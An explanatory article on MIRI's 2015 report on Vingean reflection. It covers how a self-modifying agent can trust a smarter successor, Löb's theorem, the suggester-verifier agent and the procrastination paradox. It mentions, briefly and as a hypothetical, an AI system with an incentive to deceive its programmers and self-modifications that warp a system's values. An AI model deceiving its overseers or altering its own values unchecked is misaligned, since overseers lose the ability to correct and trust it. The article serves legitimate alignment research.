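# Vingean Reflection: MIRI's 2015 Report on How an Agent Can Trust a Smarter Successor

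## The report, MIRI's research agenda, and the logic both rely on

Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents smarter than the reasoner, including later versions of the reasoner itself. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research, particularly on programs that improve themselves.

Suppose a program that runs a power grid can rewrite its own code, and has a candidate new version that plans further ahead and finds solutions the current one misses. Before handing over control, the program needs good grounds to believe that the new version will run the grid at least as well. It can't work out each decision the new version will make, because it would then already be as capable as its replacement. But it can study the replacement's code and try to prove something general about it, such as that the new version leaves the old routine only when it has a proof that doing so is an improvement.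 The old program then has to trust the new program's proofs, but here it runs into a well-known limit of mathematical logic.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set out this problem in "Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents", which appeared on 15 January 2015 as technical report 2015-2 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, the paper reviews existing work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, meaning the agents they build or turn themselves into. Some of that work is by Fallenstein and Soares (2014), whose *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* gives detailed derivations for one such agent.

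### The agenda behind the report

The paper was the fourth of six that explain MIRI's research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein had published the agenda itself a few weeks earlier, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). It poses three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to specify goals that are beneficial, and to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Vingean reflection belongs to the first challenge, along with three other topics. Work on realistic world-models is about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Decision theory is about which available action is best, a hard question for a deterministic program because it will take only one of the actions it compares. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows, caused by limited computation. For example,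 someone with the full blueprint of a complicated machine may still not know which of its chutes a ball will drop from. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each of the four topics, plus one on corrigibility (roughly, an agent's cooperation with attempts to correct it) and one on value learning.

The argument for Vingean reflection starts from a guess that people may never design a superintelligent system directly. They may instead build a generally intelligent system that creates a superintelligent one or becomes one, and the result then depends on how well the first system reasoned about what it was making. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the revised version of the agenda, compares a military drone with an artificial general that must run an entire war. Existing program verification could establish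 that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general is a different problem, because it has far more autonomy and far more room for strategies nobody foresaw.

Soares and Fallenstein consider the obvious objection that the general theory of logical uncertainty should come first and might make separate work on successors unnecessary. They agree that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. But they answer that human designers are fallible, and that so much depends on this case that it deserves its own check. They add that studying it may show what kind of logically uncertain reasoning an agent needs. This second answer is a hope about how research will go, and only results could confirm it.

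MIRI chose the agenda's topics by four criteria. The problems had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for researchers to make progress before anyone has a working design for a smarter-than-human system. They also had to be uncrowded, so the agenda leaves out program verification, which it calls crucial but which an active community already studies. They had to be focused, meaning that solving them would help align advanced systems and not simply make them more capable. Finally, they had to be problems that people cannot safely delegate to machines. An automated engineer with poor eyesight could still do good work on computer vision, but a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers cannot be trusted with any AI problem, especially the problem of removing that incentive. Vingean reflection fits this last criterion well because designers who delegate it to an AI system are already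 relying on that system's judgment about the systems it will build.

Soares and Fallenstein defend the agenda's emphasis on theory with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves showed what a machine would have to do. Nobody can build the full tree, so the account was not a practical program, but it gave people the concepts to judge practical programs. The agenda aims to lay the same kind of groundwork for general intelligence.

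This agenda was MIRI's main research program for only a few years. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", and MIRI (2016) named Jessica Taylor as its leader. Half of the research team moved to the new topics and the other half stayed with the old ones, according to MIRI's newsletter that August. At this time MIRI renamed the older agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from the new one.

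MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) describes a move in 2017 to a different, engineering-heavy line of research, which Soares judged in December 2020 to have "largely failed". His verdict did not cover the work on agent foundations, which continued at a small scale. MIRI says it turned to policy and public communication in 2023 because it had concluded that alignment research, its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In the update MIRI still promised a portfolio of research, but by August 2024 Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team. On its current *Research* page, MIRI describes alignment work as a fairly small part of what it does, and its main aim as halting the development of increasingly general AI.

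### Proof, truth and consistency

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. Its language has a symbol S for "the next number", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0, and two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts from S0 + S0. The second axiom turns this into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0. Every proof is a finite list of lines like these, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, and a simple program can check it. The set theory ZFC, in which mathematicians can do nearly all of mathematics, works the same way but is much stronger.

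In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers. The claim that a theory proves a sentence φ then becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a proof of φ. This is written □φ, with a subscript when the choice of theory matters. φ and □φ are different claims, since "1 + 1 = 2" is about addition, while □(1 + 1 = 2) is about the existence of a proof. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. The difficulty lies in going from □φ to φ.

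A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Soundness implies consistency, since 0 = 1 is false. PA is sound on the ordinary view, because its axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. So PA cannot prove ¬□(0 = 1), the sentence that expresses PA's consistency. ZFC proves that sentence, but cannot prove the corresponding sentence about ZFC.

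The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. An example in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) adds to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If the enlarged theory contained a contradiction, PA alone could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, although the new axiom is false. So an agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent has no guarantee that the successor's conclusions are true.

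### Reflection principles and Löb's theorem

A reflection principle is an axiom schema saying that whatever a given theory proves is true. For a theory T it consists of all sentences of the form □φ → φ, with □ standing for provability in T. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, whose 1968 definition Halbach quotes, explained why it takes a schema. The single sentence "everything T proves is true" needs a definition of truth for the language of T, and Alfred Tarski had shown that T cannot supply one. (The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "reflection principle", which asks a person's present credences to agree with the credences that person expects to hold later, is a different idea.)

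Anyone who relies on T presumably believes every instance of the schema, yet T cannot prove them all unless it is inconsistent. When φ is 0 = 1, the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to ¬□(0 = 1), because T refutes 0 = 1. A theory that proved its own reflection schema would therefore prove its own consistency. Halbach also gives a direct argument that needs fewer assumptions. Gödel's method of self-reference produces a sentence γ that T proves equivalent to "γ is not provable in T". Suppose T also proves the reflection instance for γ.

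1. By the equivalence, T proves □γ → ¬γ.
2. By the reflection instance, T proves □γ → γ.
3. Since □γ leads to both γ and ¬γ, T proves ¬□γ.
4. By the equivalence again, ¬□γ gives γ, so T proves γ.
5. Because T proves γ, it also proves □γ, which contradicts line 3.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a sharper result, now called Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ for a particular φ, then T proves φ. This doesn't restrict PA for "1 + 1 = 2", since PA proves that sentence and the conditional follows from it. For "1 + 1 = 3", it means that PA, if consistent, cannot prove even "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3". The restriction also applies to some true sentences. The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colorings of finite sets, is true but not provable in PA, so PA cannot prove that if PA proves the theorem, then the theorem is true.

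Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few steps. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which says that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding ¬φ to T produces no contradiction. So the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ. A theory can therefore prove that φ is true if provable only when it already proves φ.

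The schema so far is local reflection, which treats sentences one at a time. Uniform reflection covers a whole family of sentences in a single statement: for all n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n). Let φ(n) be the claim "the number n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". For any particular n, PA can decode the number and check the claim. So if PA is consistent, it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but it does not prove "for all n, φ(n)", because that sentence states that PA is consistent. Local reflection supplies a separate axiom for each instance, and a finite proof can use only finitely many of them. Uniform reflection covers all numbers at once. Over PA, as Halbach notes, it is equivalent to the principle that if every instance φ(n) is provable, then φ holds of every number. Fallenstein and Soares state their assumption about trust in the uniform form. Their agent codes observations and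 actions as numbers, and it has to trust its successor across everything the successor may observe and do, without checking each case.

One theory can still prove another's reflection schema. Adding the reflection schema for T to T gives a stronger theory, T₁, which proves that T is consistent. T₁ cannot prove its own reflection schema, but a further theory, T₂, can include it, and the sequence continues in the same way. Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939.

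People who use PA do not seem constrained by this limit, because they accept that PA is sound without requiring a proof in PA. Philosophers of mathematics call this an implicit commitment: whoever accepts a theory ought also to accept its soundness, even though the soundness claim does not follow from the axioms. Halbach points out that this move is not always safe. Adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory, but adding that theory's own consistency statement makes it inconsistent. In any case, the move requires accepting a claim that the theory does not prove, which an agent that acts only on proofs in T cannot do.

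## Why a smarter successor must be judged without predicting its actions

According to the Vingean principle, an agent cannot work out what a smarter successor will do in each situation, so it cannot check that each action is good and needs general proofs about the successor instead. Soares and Fallenstein trace the name to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named the principle after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge had stressed in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict what smarter-than-human agents will do. He had already met this difficulty when writing fiction. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital (a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment), he describes extrapolating technology until it produced minds greater than human ones and reaching "a place where extrapolation breaks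 down and new models must be applied".

### The argument and its weak points

Call the agent that builds a successor the parent. The argument for the principle then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the parent can work out what the successor would do in every situation it might face.
2. In each situation, the parent could then do the same thing itself.
3. The parent would therefore already perform as well as the successor.
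4. But the successor is smarter and performs better. So the parent cannot predict it in every situation.
5. The parent has to decide whether to build the successor before those situations arise. It must therefore decide on general grounds, from what it knows about the successor's design.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates such general grounds. Its programmers could not predict each of its moves. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, anyone who could do so could have made the same moves and played at least as well. The programmers did not know how Kasparov would reply either. But they knew how the program searched the tree of possible moves, so they could conclude that it was "trying to win", as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* puts it. That is, in every position, including those no programmer had considered, the program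 looked ahead, scored the positions it reached, and picked the move that led to the best score for its own side. Chess is an easy case, however, because the rules define winning and Deep Blue could not rewrite its own code.

A reader commenting below Arbital's article disputes that Deep Blue is smarter than people. With enough paper and time, a person could do its calculations by hand and predict every move. On this view, the computer is only faster, and the principle applies to it only under a time limit. That seems right, and the principle is best read to mean that the parent cannot predict the successor with the time and computing power it has for the decision. Real agents always face such a limit. A program running a power grid, for example, could not spend a year reproducing one minute of its successor's decisions.

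Step 2 assumes that the parent can see and do whatever the successor can. A successor that differs only by having better sensors might be entirely predictable and still worth building. The principle applies only to successors that reason better than the parent.

Some of a smarter agent's actions can still be predicted under the principle. Arbital limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe. Even in chess, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Soares and Fallenstein's wording allows for such cases, since they deny only that a parent can check what its successor would do in all scenarios. A parent can still run the successor's code on a sample of simulated situations and may learn a good deal, but the results give weaker grounds for confidence about situations unlike the simulated ones. Yudkowsky argued in an October 2013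 conversation about research strategy, which MIRI (2014) published, that ten thousand trials in simulation and one in the real world are not draws from the same distribution.

Vingean uncertainty is the state of mind of someone watching a very strong player. As observers become more confident of a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. An agent is reflectively stable if it thinks the way it wants to think. An agent with a harmful goal could be reflectively stable, if it would keep the goal when it rewrote itself. The Vingean principle is about what kind of knowledge an agent can use in judging successors, not which successors it will want.

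Vingean reflection, which means reasoning under that principle, also applies to agents that do not rewrite their code. Arbital gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what it will think, but it would not keep thinking if it expected to spend the minute trying to lose.

### Why expected utility maximization breaks the principle

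Expected utility maximization is the usual model of a rational agent. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action. It then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In the abstract MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares say that this framework fails to reflect the Vingean principle.

The trouble comes from the way the model handles later decisions. The textbook method is backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the present. Write h for the history of actions and observations so far, and V(h) for the highest expected utility the agent can reach from there. Then

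V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over the observations o that may follow action a. To value its first action, the agent needs V for every history that might come after it, and to find V for a history it has to find the best action there.

Suppose a program that runs a power grid is deciding whether to hand control to a successor. Demand tomorrow will be high or low, and a reserve plant can run or stay off.

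| Demand | Probability | Utility if the plant runs | Utility if it stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Low | 0.7 | 5 | 9 |

The current program always runs the plant, which gives an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. The successor will choose after it sees the demand. Working backward, the parent finds that the successor should run the plant when demand is high and leave it off when demand is low. Handing over to such a successor is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.7, so the parent hands over. But the parent has now worked out everything the successor will do. If the parent can also see the demand, it could follow the same rule itself, so the successor is no smarter.

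The calculation also grows quickly with the number of actions. Suppose the successor takes 20 actions and sees one of two observations before each. There are 2 possible observation histories before the first action, 4 before the second, and 2²⁰ before the last. That makes 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 histories in total, and a parent that checks a fixed successor case by case must work out the successor's action for each. A parent that plans from scratch, with two actions to compare each time, must also include past actions in the histories, which brings the total to 733,007,751,850 decision points.

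Backward induction is the wrong model because the parent finishes the calculation with a complete list of the successor's actions, which leaves no decisions to trust the successor with. This is true whatever the number of cases, and a computer could get through two million of them.

A single sentence of the form "for every history h, the action the successor takes at h has property P" covers all 2,097,150 cases, so the parent can prove it without listing them. According to Arbital, a parent should refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every". For example, suppose that the successor's final instruction before it sends a command to the grid lowers any voltage above a safe maximum to that maximum. If no other code can send commands or change this instruction, the parent can prove that no command will ever exceed the maximum without knowing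 how the successor chose the voltage. To prove that the successor's choices are good, and not merely within limits, the parent may have to rely on the successor's own reasoning, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems are obstacles to doing so.

Under standard probability theory, a parent that knows its successor's code cannot assign probabilities to the successor's actions as a way to avoid deriving them. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and what a program does with a given input follows logically from its code. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the classical model's failure in these terms in *Embedded Agency*. For a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future actions are rational amounts to knowing the particular optimal policy its future self will follow. It cannot trust its future self in general without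 knowing the details, though people routinely do. A driver visiting a new city, for example, plans the route beforehand but works out some of the steps on the way.

Demski and Garrabrant find a related difficulty in updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its reactions to all possible observations in advance. The earlier, less capable self has to choose among all the complete plans. In the example above, with two actions available each time, there are 2 to the power 2,097,150 such plans, a number with more than 630,000 digits. Work on expected utility has nevertheless continued, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time.

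### The case for formal proof

Fallenstein and Soares study agents that reason about their successors by formal proof, because a proof can establish a general claim without working through each case. They call proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. They concede that real-world agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but hope the work will yield insights for more realistic approaches.

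The research agenda gives a more practical reason. Engineers already use formal logical systems where they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. An AI system might likewise verify its most dangerous self-modifications formally, even if it did most of its reasoning in other ways. Amin argues for a similar arrangement in the more recent *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. If a self-modifying program has to supply a proof with each modification, people can establish properties of the whole system even though its behavior changes while it runs.

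Soares and Fallenstein also consider whether Gödel's limits are artifacts of logical models that will disappear once agents reason with probabilities. They answer that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. This is evidence that probabilities alone do not remove the problem, though a better probabilistic method might.

### Whether the logical obstacle matters in practice

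Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, argued that it probably does not. He was commenting on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director. Steinhardt wrote that people predict their own and others' behavior without proofs, and that nobody had shown why AI systems should be different. Researchers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no general procedure can do this for every program. In the October 2013 conversation, Steinhardt had also disputed that AI researchers widely regarded reflection as an important problem.

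Steinhardt offered a concrete alternative. Suppose an AI system wants to replace the part of its code that chooses actions, and to verify that, from some point on, the new part will always yield more utility than the old one. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, and record a link from one group to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. The record would include every path the real system can take, and possibly some it cannot, so a guarantee that holds for every recorded path also holds for the real system. A computer can check such a guarantee. The method is weak, but the AI system could choose modifications that are easy to verify. More generally, it could accept only modifications that come with a proof of safety.

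Benja Fallenstein replied in the same thread. At the time, Fallenstein was studying mathematical models of human and animal behavior at Bristol University and had attended two MIRI workshops, according to MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Fallenstein agreed that researchers can verify many useful programs, and said that the worry was never about undecidability. MIRI's work starts from the idea of requiring a proof with each modification, which Fallenstein called "precisely the 'obvious' strategy". The strategy is appealing because we believe that a modification is safe if there is a proof that it is safe. But this belief is a reflection principle, and an AI system that acts only on proofs cannot establish it for its own theory.

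Fallenstein shows why the AI system would need the belief by imagining a chain of a million systems, each of which designs the next. When people approve the first system, they cannot check the last one line by line, because its code does not exist yet and its designer will be far more capable than they are. They would have to argue that each system builds only safe successors, so that safety passes down the chain. The first system must be able to argue in the same way. Steinhardt's method works on a proposed modification that can be inspected, and it is not obvious how it would extend to such a chain.

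Fallenstein replies that human self-prediction is not reliable enough. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes to itself, without losing its values. Fallenstein expects it either to fail or to stop well short of a billion changes, because ordinary reasoning could not give it enough confidence in each one. Yudkowsky made a similar claim in the October conversation, calling each self-modification "a potentially critical failure" because one error can permanently warp the system.

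The more changes a system makes, the more reliable each one must be. If each change fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n changes all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With one failure in a thousand, a thousand changes all succeed only about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance that all changes succeed, the failure rate can be no higher than about one in ten thousand for a hundred changes, or one in a hundred billion for a billion changes. The argument is therefore strong if an AI system makes an enormous number of changes and cannot undo its mistakes, but much weaker if it makes a few large changes and people can test and reverse each one.

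Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt thought there was probably some form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to logic, that escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt essentially agreed, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and doubted that ordinary AI research alone would find a safe form. Steinhardt also complained that MIRI had produced no concrete example of the obstacle. Fallenstein could point only to toy models, and said that nobody could write down a real self-rewriting system with general intelligence because nobody could yet write down any generally intelligent system.

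Similar doubts came up in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers. Soares (2016) quotes and answers the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. One reviewer thought reflection was unlikely to be a serious issue for practical AI systems, and probably no problem at all for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. The reviewer did allow room for legitimate disagreement. Another expected AI agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps but are not based on theorem proving.

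Soares agreed with much of this, including the prediction that principled probabilistic reasoning would not run into similar problems. He thought practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because it was mathematics' main tool for representing claims such as "this program outputs 7", and would give it up for a better one. Paul Christiano, whose work on probabilistic logic had come out of a MIRI workshop, had defended the research on similar grounds in the 2013 thread. He wrote that, whether or not self-prediction is hard in practice, no known formal framework could capture the thought that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs correspond to reality.

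Soares argued that heuristics do not make the problem irrelevant. If a heuristic approximates a method that would fail, the heuristic probably will not work well either, and self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. This is a reason to look for a sound method of self-trust, but not to expect that practical systems will fail without one. Soares granted that there were good reasons to think the problem might not need solving yet. He traced the remaining disagreement to how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and to how far basic research can influence which kind of advanced AI arrives first.

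## Two ways a proof-based agent fails: too little trust and too much

Fallenstein and Soares study a cautious rule for an agent that judges successors by proof. The agent leaves its default course only if it has a proof that doing so is at least as good. If it reasons in an ordinary theory such as ZFC, it cannot approve a successor that works just as it does, at least not by a general argument. If its designers make it trusting enough to approve such a successor, it can put off an important task forever.

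### The suggester-verifier agent

The model builds on work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat an agent as part of the world it acts on. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent, assumes that its later versions will maximize expected utility. An agent in Orseau and Ring's framework instead has to treat its later versions as part of the environment and establish that they will behave well. It can then use the same tools to evaluate a complete redesign and a decision to leave its code unchanged, since both determine what will act next.

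Fallenstein and Soares look at one decision at a time. The agent makes an observation o and takes an action a, which includes both outward behavior, such as moving a robot arm, and the state of the agent's own code afterward. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that it can prove statements about EU without ever having to calculate its value.

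A suggester-verifier agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action f(o) for each observation, and a suggester, an intelligent component that the agent does not fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action a, but it has to attach a proof, in a formal theory T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a. If the proof contains a mistake, or the suggester offers nothing, the agent takes f(o).

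This arrangement lets designers use a clever component without relying on its good intentions. The fallback can simply be "do nothing", which probably won't solve any important problem but is unlikely to destroy the world. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to Ben Goertzel's aim of building an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback and the proof check are there to prevent destruction, while the benefit has to come from the suggester's proposals.

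The guarantee depends on T being sound. If it is, the agent always does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it takes either the fallback action or one that T has proved to be no worse. The designers can simply believe that T is sound, but the agent has difficulty when it has to make the same argument about a successor.

### What the agent must prove about its successor

Suppose the program running the power grid is a suggester-verifier agent. Its fallback is its old routine, which always runs the reserve plant. If we divide the utilities in the earlier table by 10 to fit the scale, running the plant is worth 0.8 when demand is high and 0.5 when it is low, or 0.59 on average.

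The suggester now proposes an action a that replaces the program with a successor. The successor is also a suggester-verifier agent, with the same fallback but a better suggester. The successor will observe o′ with probability P′(o′) and then take an action s′(o′), which it chooses by checking proofs in a theory T′. Its fallback action is f′(o′), and EU′ measures expected utility at the time it acts. The parent must prove in T that a is at least as good as its own fallback, and the argument runs as follows.

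1. The value of building the successor is the average value of what the successor does: EU(o, a) = Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, s′(o′)). (The full model adds a term for the chance that the successor never gets to observe and act in the normal way.)
2. The new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one: Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
3. For every o′, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
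4. Whenever T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, it really is.
5. By steps 3 and 4, EU′(o′, s′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for every o′.
6. By steps 1, 2 and 5, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), which is what the suggester had to prove.

In the grid example, the parent can conclude from step 5 that the successor will achieve at least 0.8 when demand is high and at least 0.5 when demand is low, so its average will be at least 0.59. The successor might turn the plant off when demand is low and average 0.87, but the parent doesn't have to know that. The argument satisfies the Vingean principle because it refers to the successor's actions only in general terms.

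Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment and the two fallback policies, and step 3 is about code. Only step 4 goes from "T′ proves it" to "it is true", so only step 4 needs a reflection principle.

The parent can't replace step 4 by checking the successor's proofs, because the successor has not produced them yet. If there are finitely many possible observations, the parent could in principle do without general trust in T′ by running the successor on each observation and checking every resulting proof. But a parent cannot predict a smarter successor case by case in this way.

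### The Löbian obstacle

The parent would naturally like its successor to use the same theory, so that T′ = T. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a version of the agenda described earlier, states that such an agent should be able to argue that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons much as it does and its own reasoning is sound. The designers relied on the same argument when they chose the architecture.

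With T′ = T, step 4 becomes a claim in T about T's own proofs. Logicians can use Gödel's method of self-reference to write down a theory T that extends ZFC and includes the reflection schema for itself. But the instance for 0 = 1 lets T prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem T is inconsistent and proves every sentence. The suggester could then find a valid proof for any action, including shutting down the grid.

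Löb's theorem also prevents a designer from avoiding this by leaving out the general schema and giving T only what step 4 requires. Let φ(o′, a′) be the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)), and let ψ be the claim that φ(o′, a′) holds for every observation and action. Suppose T contains step 4 for φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves φ(o′, a′) for each observation and action.
2. By step 4, all those inequalities are then true, so ψ is true.
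3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → ψ.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ.

ψ implies that no action is ever worse than the fallback, which makes the fallback the worst possible policy. In the grid example, leaving the plant off when demand is high is worth 0.2 and running it is worth 0.8, so T would prove that 0.2 ≥ 0.8. Even this narrow form of self-trust makes T useless for choosing actions.

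If parent and successor both use plain ZFC, this contradiction does not arise, but the parent no longer has step 4, so it cannot complete the general argument for its successor, even if the only change is an improvement. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013. It also affects an agent that wants to stay as it is, because in this model leaving the code unchanged means choosing an identical successor.

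*A simple model of the loebstacle* gives an example in which the obstacle makes an agent give up a reward. Agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on decide in turn whether to quit, explode or continue. Quitting yields 0 and exploding yields −10. If agent n continues, it gets 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent's choice yields. If every agent continues, agent 0 receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

Each agent works through a list that pairs actions with utility levels, starting with the highest levels. It takes the first action that PA proves will reach its paired level. Suppose agent 1's list begins with exploding, paired with a level above −10. Exploding yields exactly −10, so agent 1 will not find a proof that it reaches that level and will move on to other options.

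But agent 0 cannot prove that agent 1 will move on. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so agent 1's first search would succeed and agent 1 would explode. To rule this out, agent 0 would have to prove in PA that PA is consistent. As far as it can prove, continuing might yield only 1 − 10 = −9. So it quits, provided its own list includes some level above −9 and no higher than 0.

Self-trust can succeed in the same model. Suppose PA proves that every agent's list begins with continuing, at a level slightly below what the agent would get if everyone continued. Let C be the claim that every agent continues. If PA proves C, then it also proves that continuing reaches the required level, so each agent's first search succeeds and C is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. Löb's theorem, which prevented self-trust in the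 earlier case, produces it here. But the trust disappears if the agents must consider exploding first, and an agent's confidence in its successors should not depend on the order of a list.

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another agent of the same kind. They point out that it cannot prove that a rewrite using the machine's own theory is consistent. It also cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback, because it cannot rule out that the fallback machine is inconsistent and might, by luck, accept a proof for the best possible policy.

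### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. Waiting leaves its code unchanged and puts it in the same situation at the next step, so the utility of waiting is the utility of whatever the agent does next. Pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback action, so the agent needs a proof that waiting is at least as good before it can wait.

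If the agent fully trusts its future self, the suggester can supply one:

1. If the agent waits now, it will either press or wait at the next step.
2. If it presses then, the utility is 1.
3. If it waits then, it will have checked a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. What it proves is true, so the utility is again 1.
4. Waiting now is therefore at least as good as pressing now.

The agent accepts the proof and waits. Every later step is identical, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after the person who keeps putting work off. The proof has the same form as the one used to approve the new grid program, and its third step uses the same reflection principle.

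Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem extends beyond agents whose theories are inconsistent, like this one, because the informal reasoning depends only on the agent trusting its successor enough. They report that versions of the paradox had already exposed faults in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle. One of these, by Christiano and colleagues, uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, describes the same failure in a design called Marcello's Waterfall, which gets past the obstacle but will put off its goal forever because it trusts its future self.

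Agents can procrastinate even when they reason with probabilities. Suppose each agent in a sequence must press a button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let bₙ be the probability, according to the agents' shared beliefs, that agent n or a later one presses. If bₙ is less than 1, then bₙ₊₁ is too, since any press from agent n + 1 onward also counts toward bₙ. But then agent n is not certain of a later press, so it presses, and bₙ should have been 1. The beliefs are therefore consistent only if every bₙ is 1. Each agent's certainty then rests on the next agent's, and none of them has to press.

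An agent that uses plain ZFC does better here. It lacks the reflection principle, so it cannot take the third step and cannot prove that waiting is safe. It therefore takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle can be seen as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. This result also depends on the designers' choice of fallback. If the fallback were waiting, and the suggester never proposed pressing, the ZFC agent would wait forever too.

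The obstacle and the paradox both come from one constraint on self-trust. The grid program needs to trust its successor's proofs to accept an improvement, but the button agent uses the same trust to justify doing nothing. Any way around the obstacle has to let an agent accept improvements without also letting it justify doing nothing.

### Discounting, deadlines and endless delay

Some readers doubt that the paradox matters, because it needs both an endless future and a utility function with no penalty for delay. If the agent knows the last step at which it can press, it has to press then because it cannot leave the task for later. Discounting also defeats the argument for waiting. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the utility of a press by 0.9. By trusting its future self, the agent can now conclude only that waiting is worth at least 0.9, while pressing immediately is worth 1.

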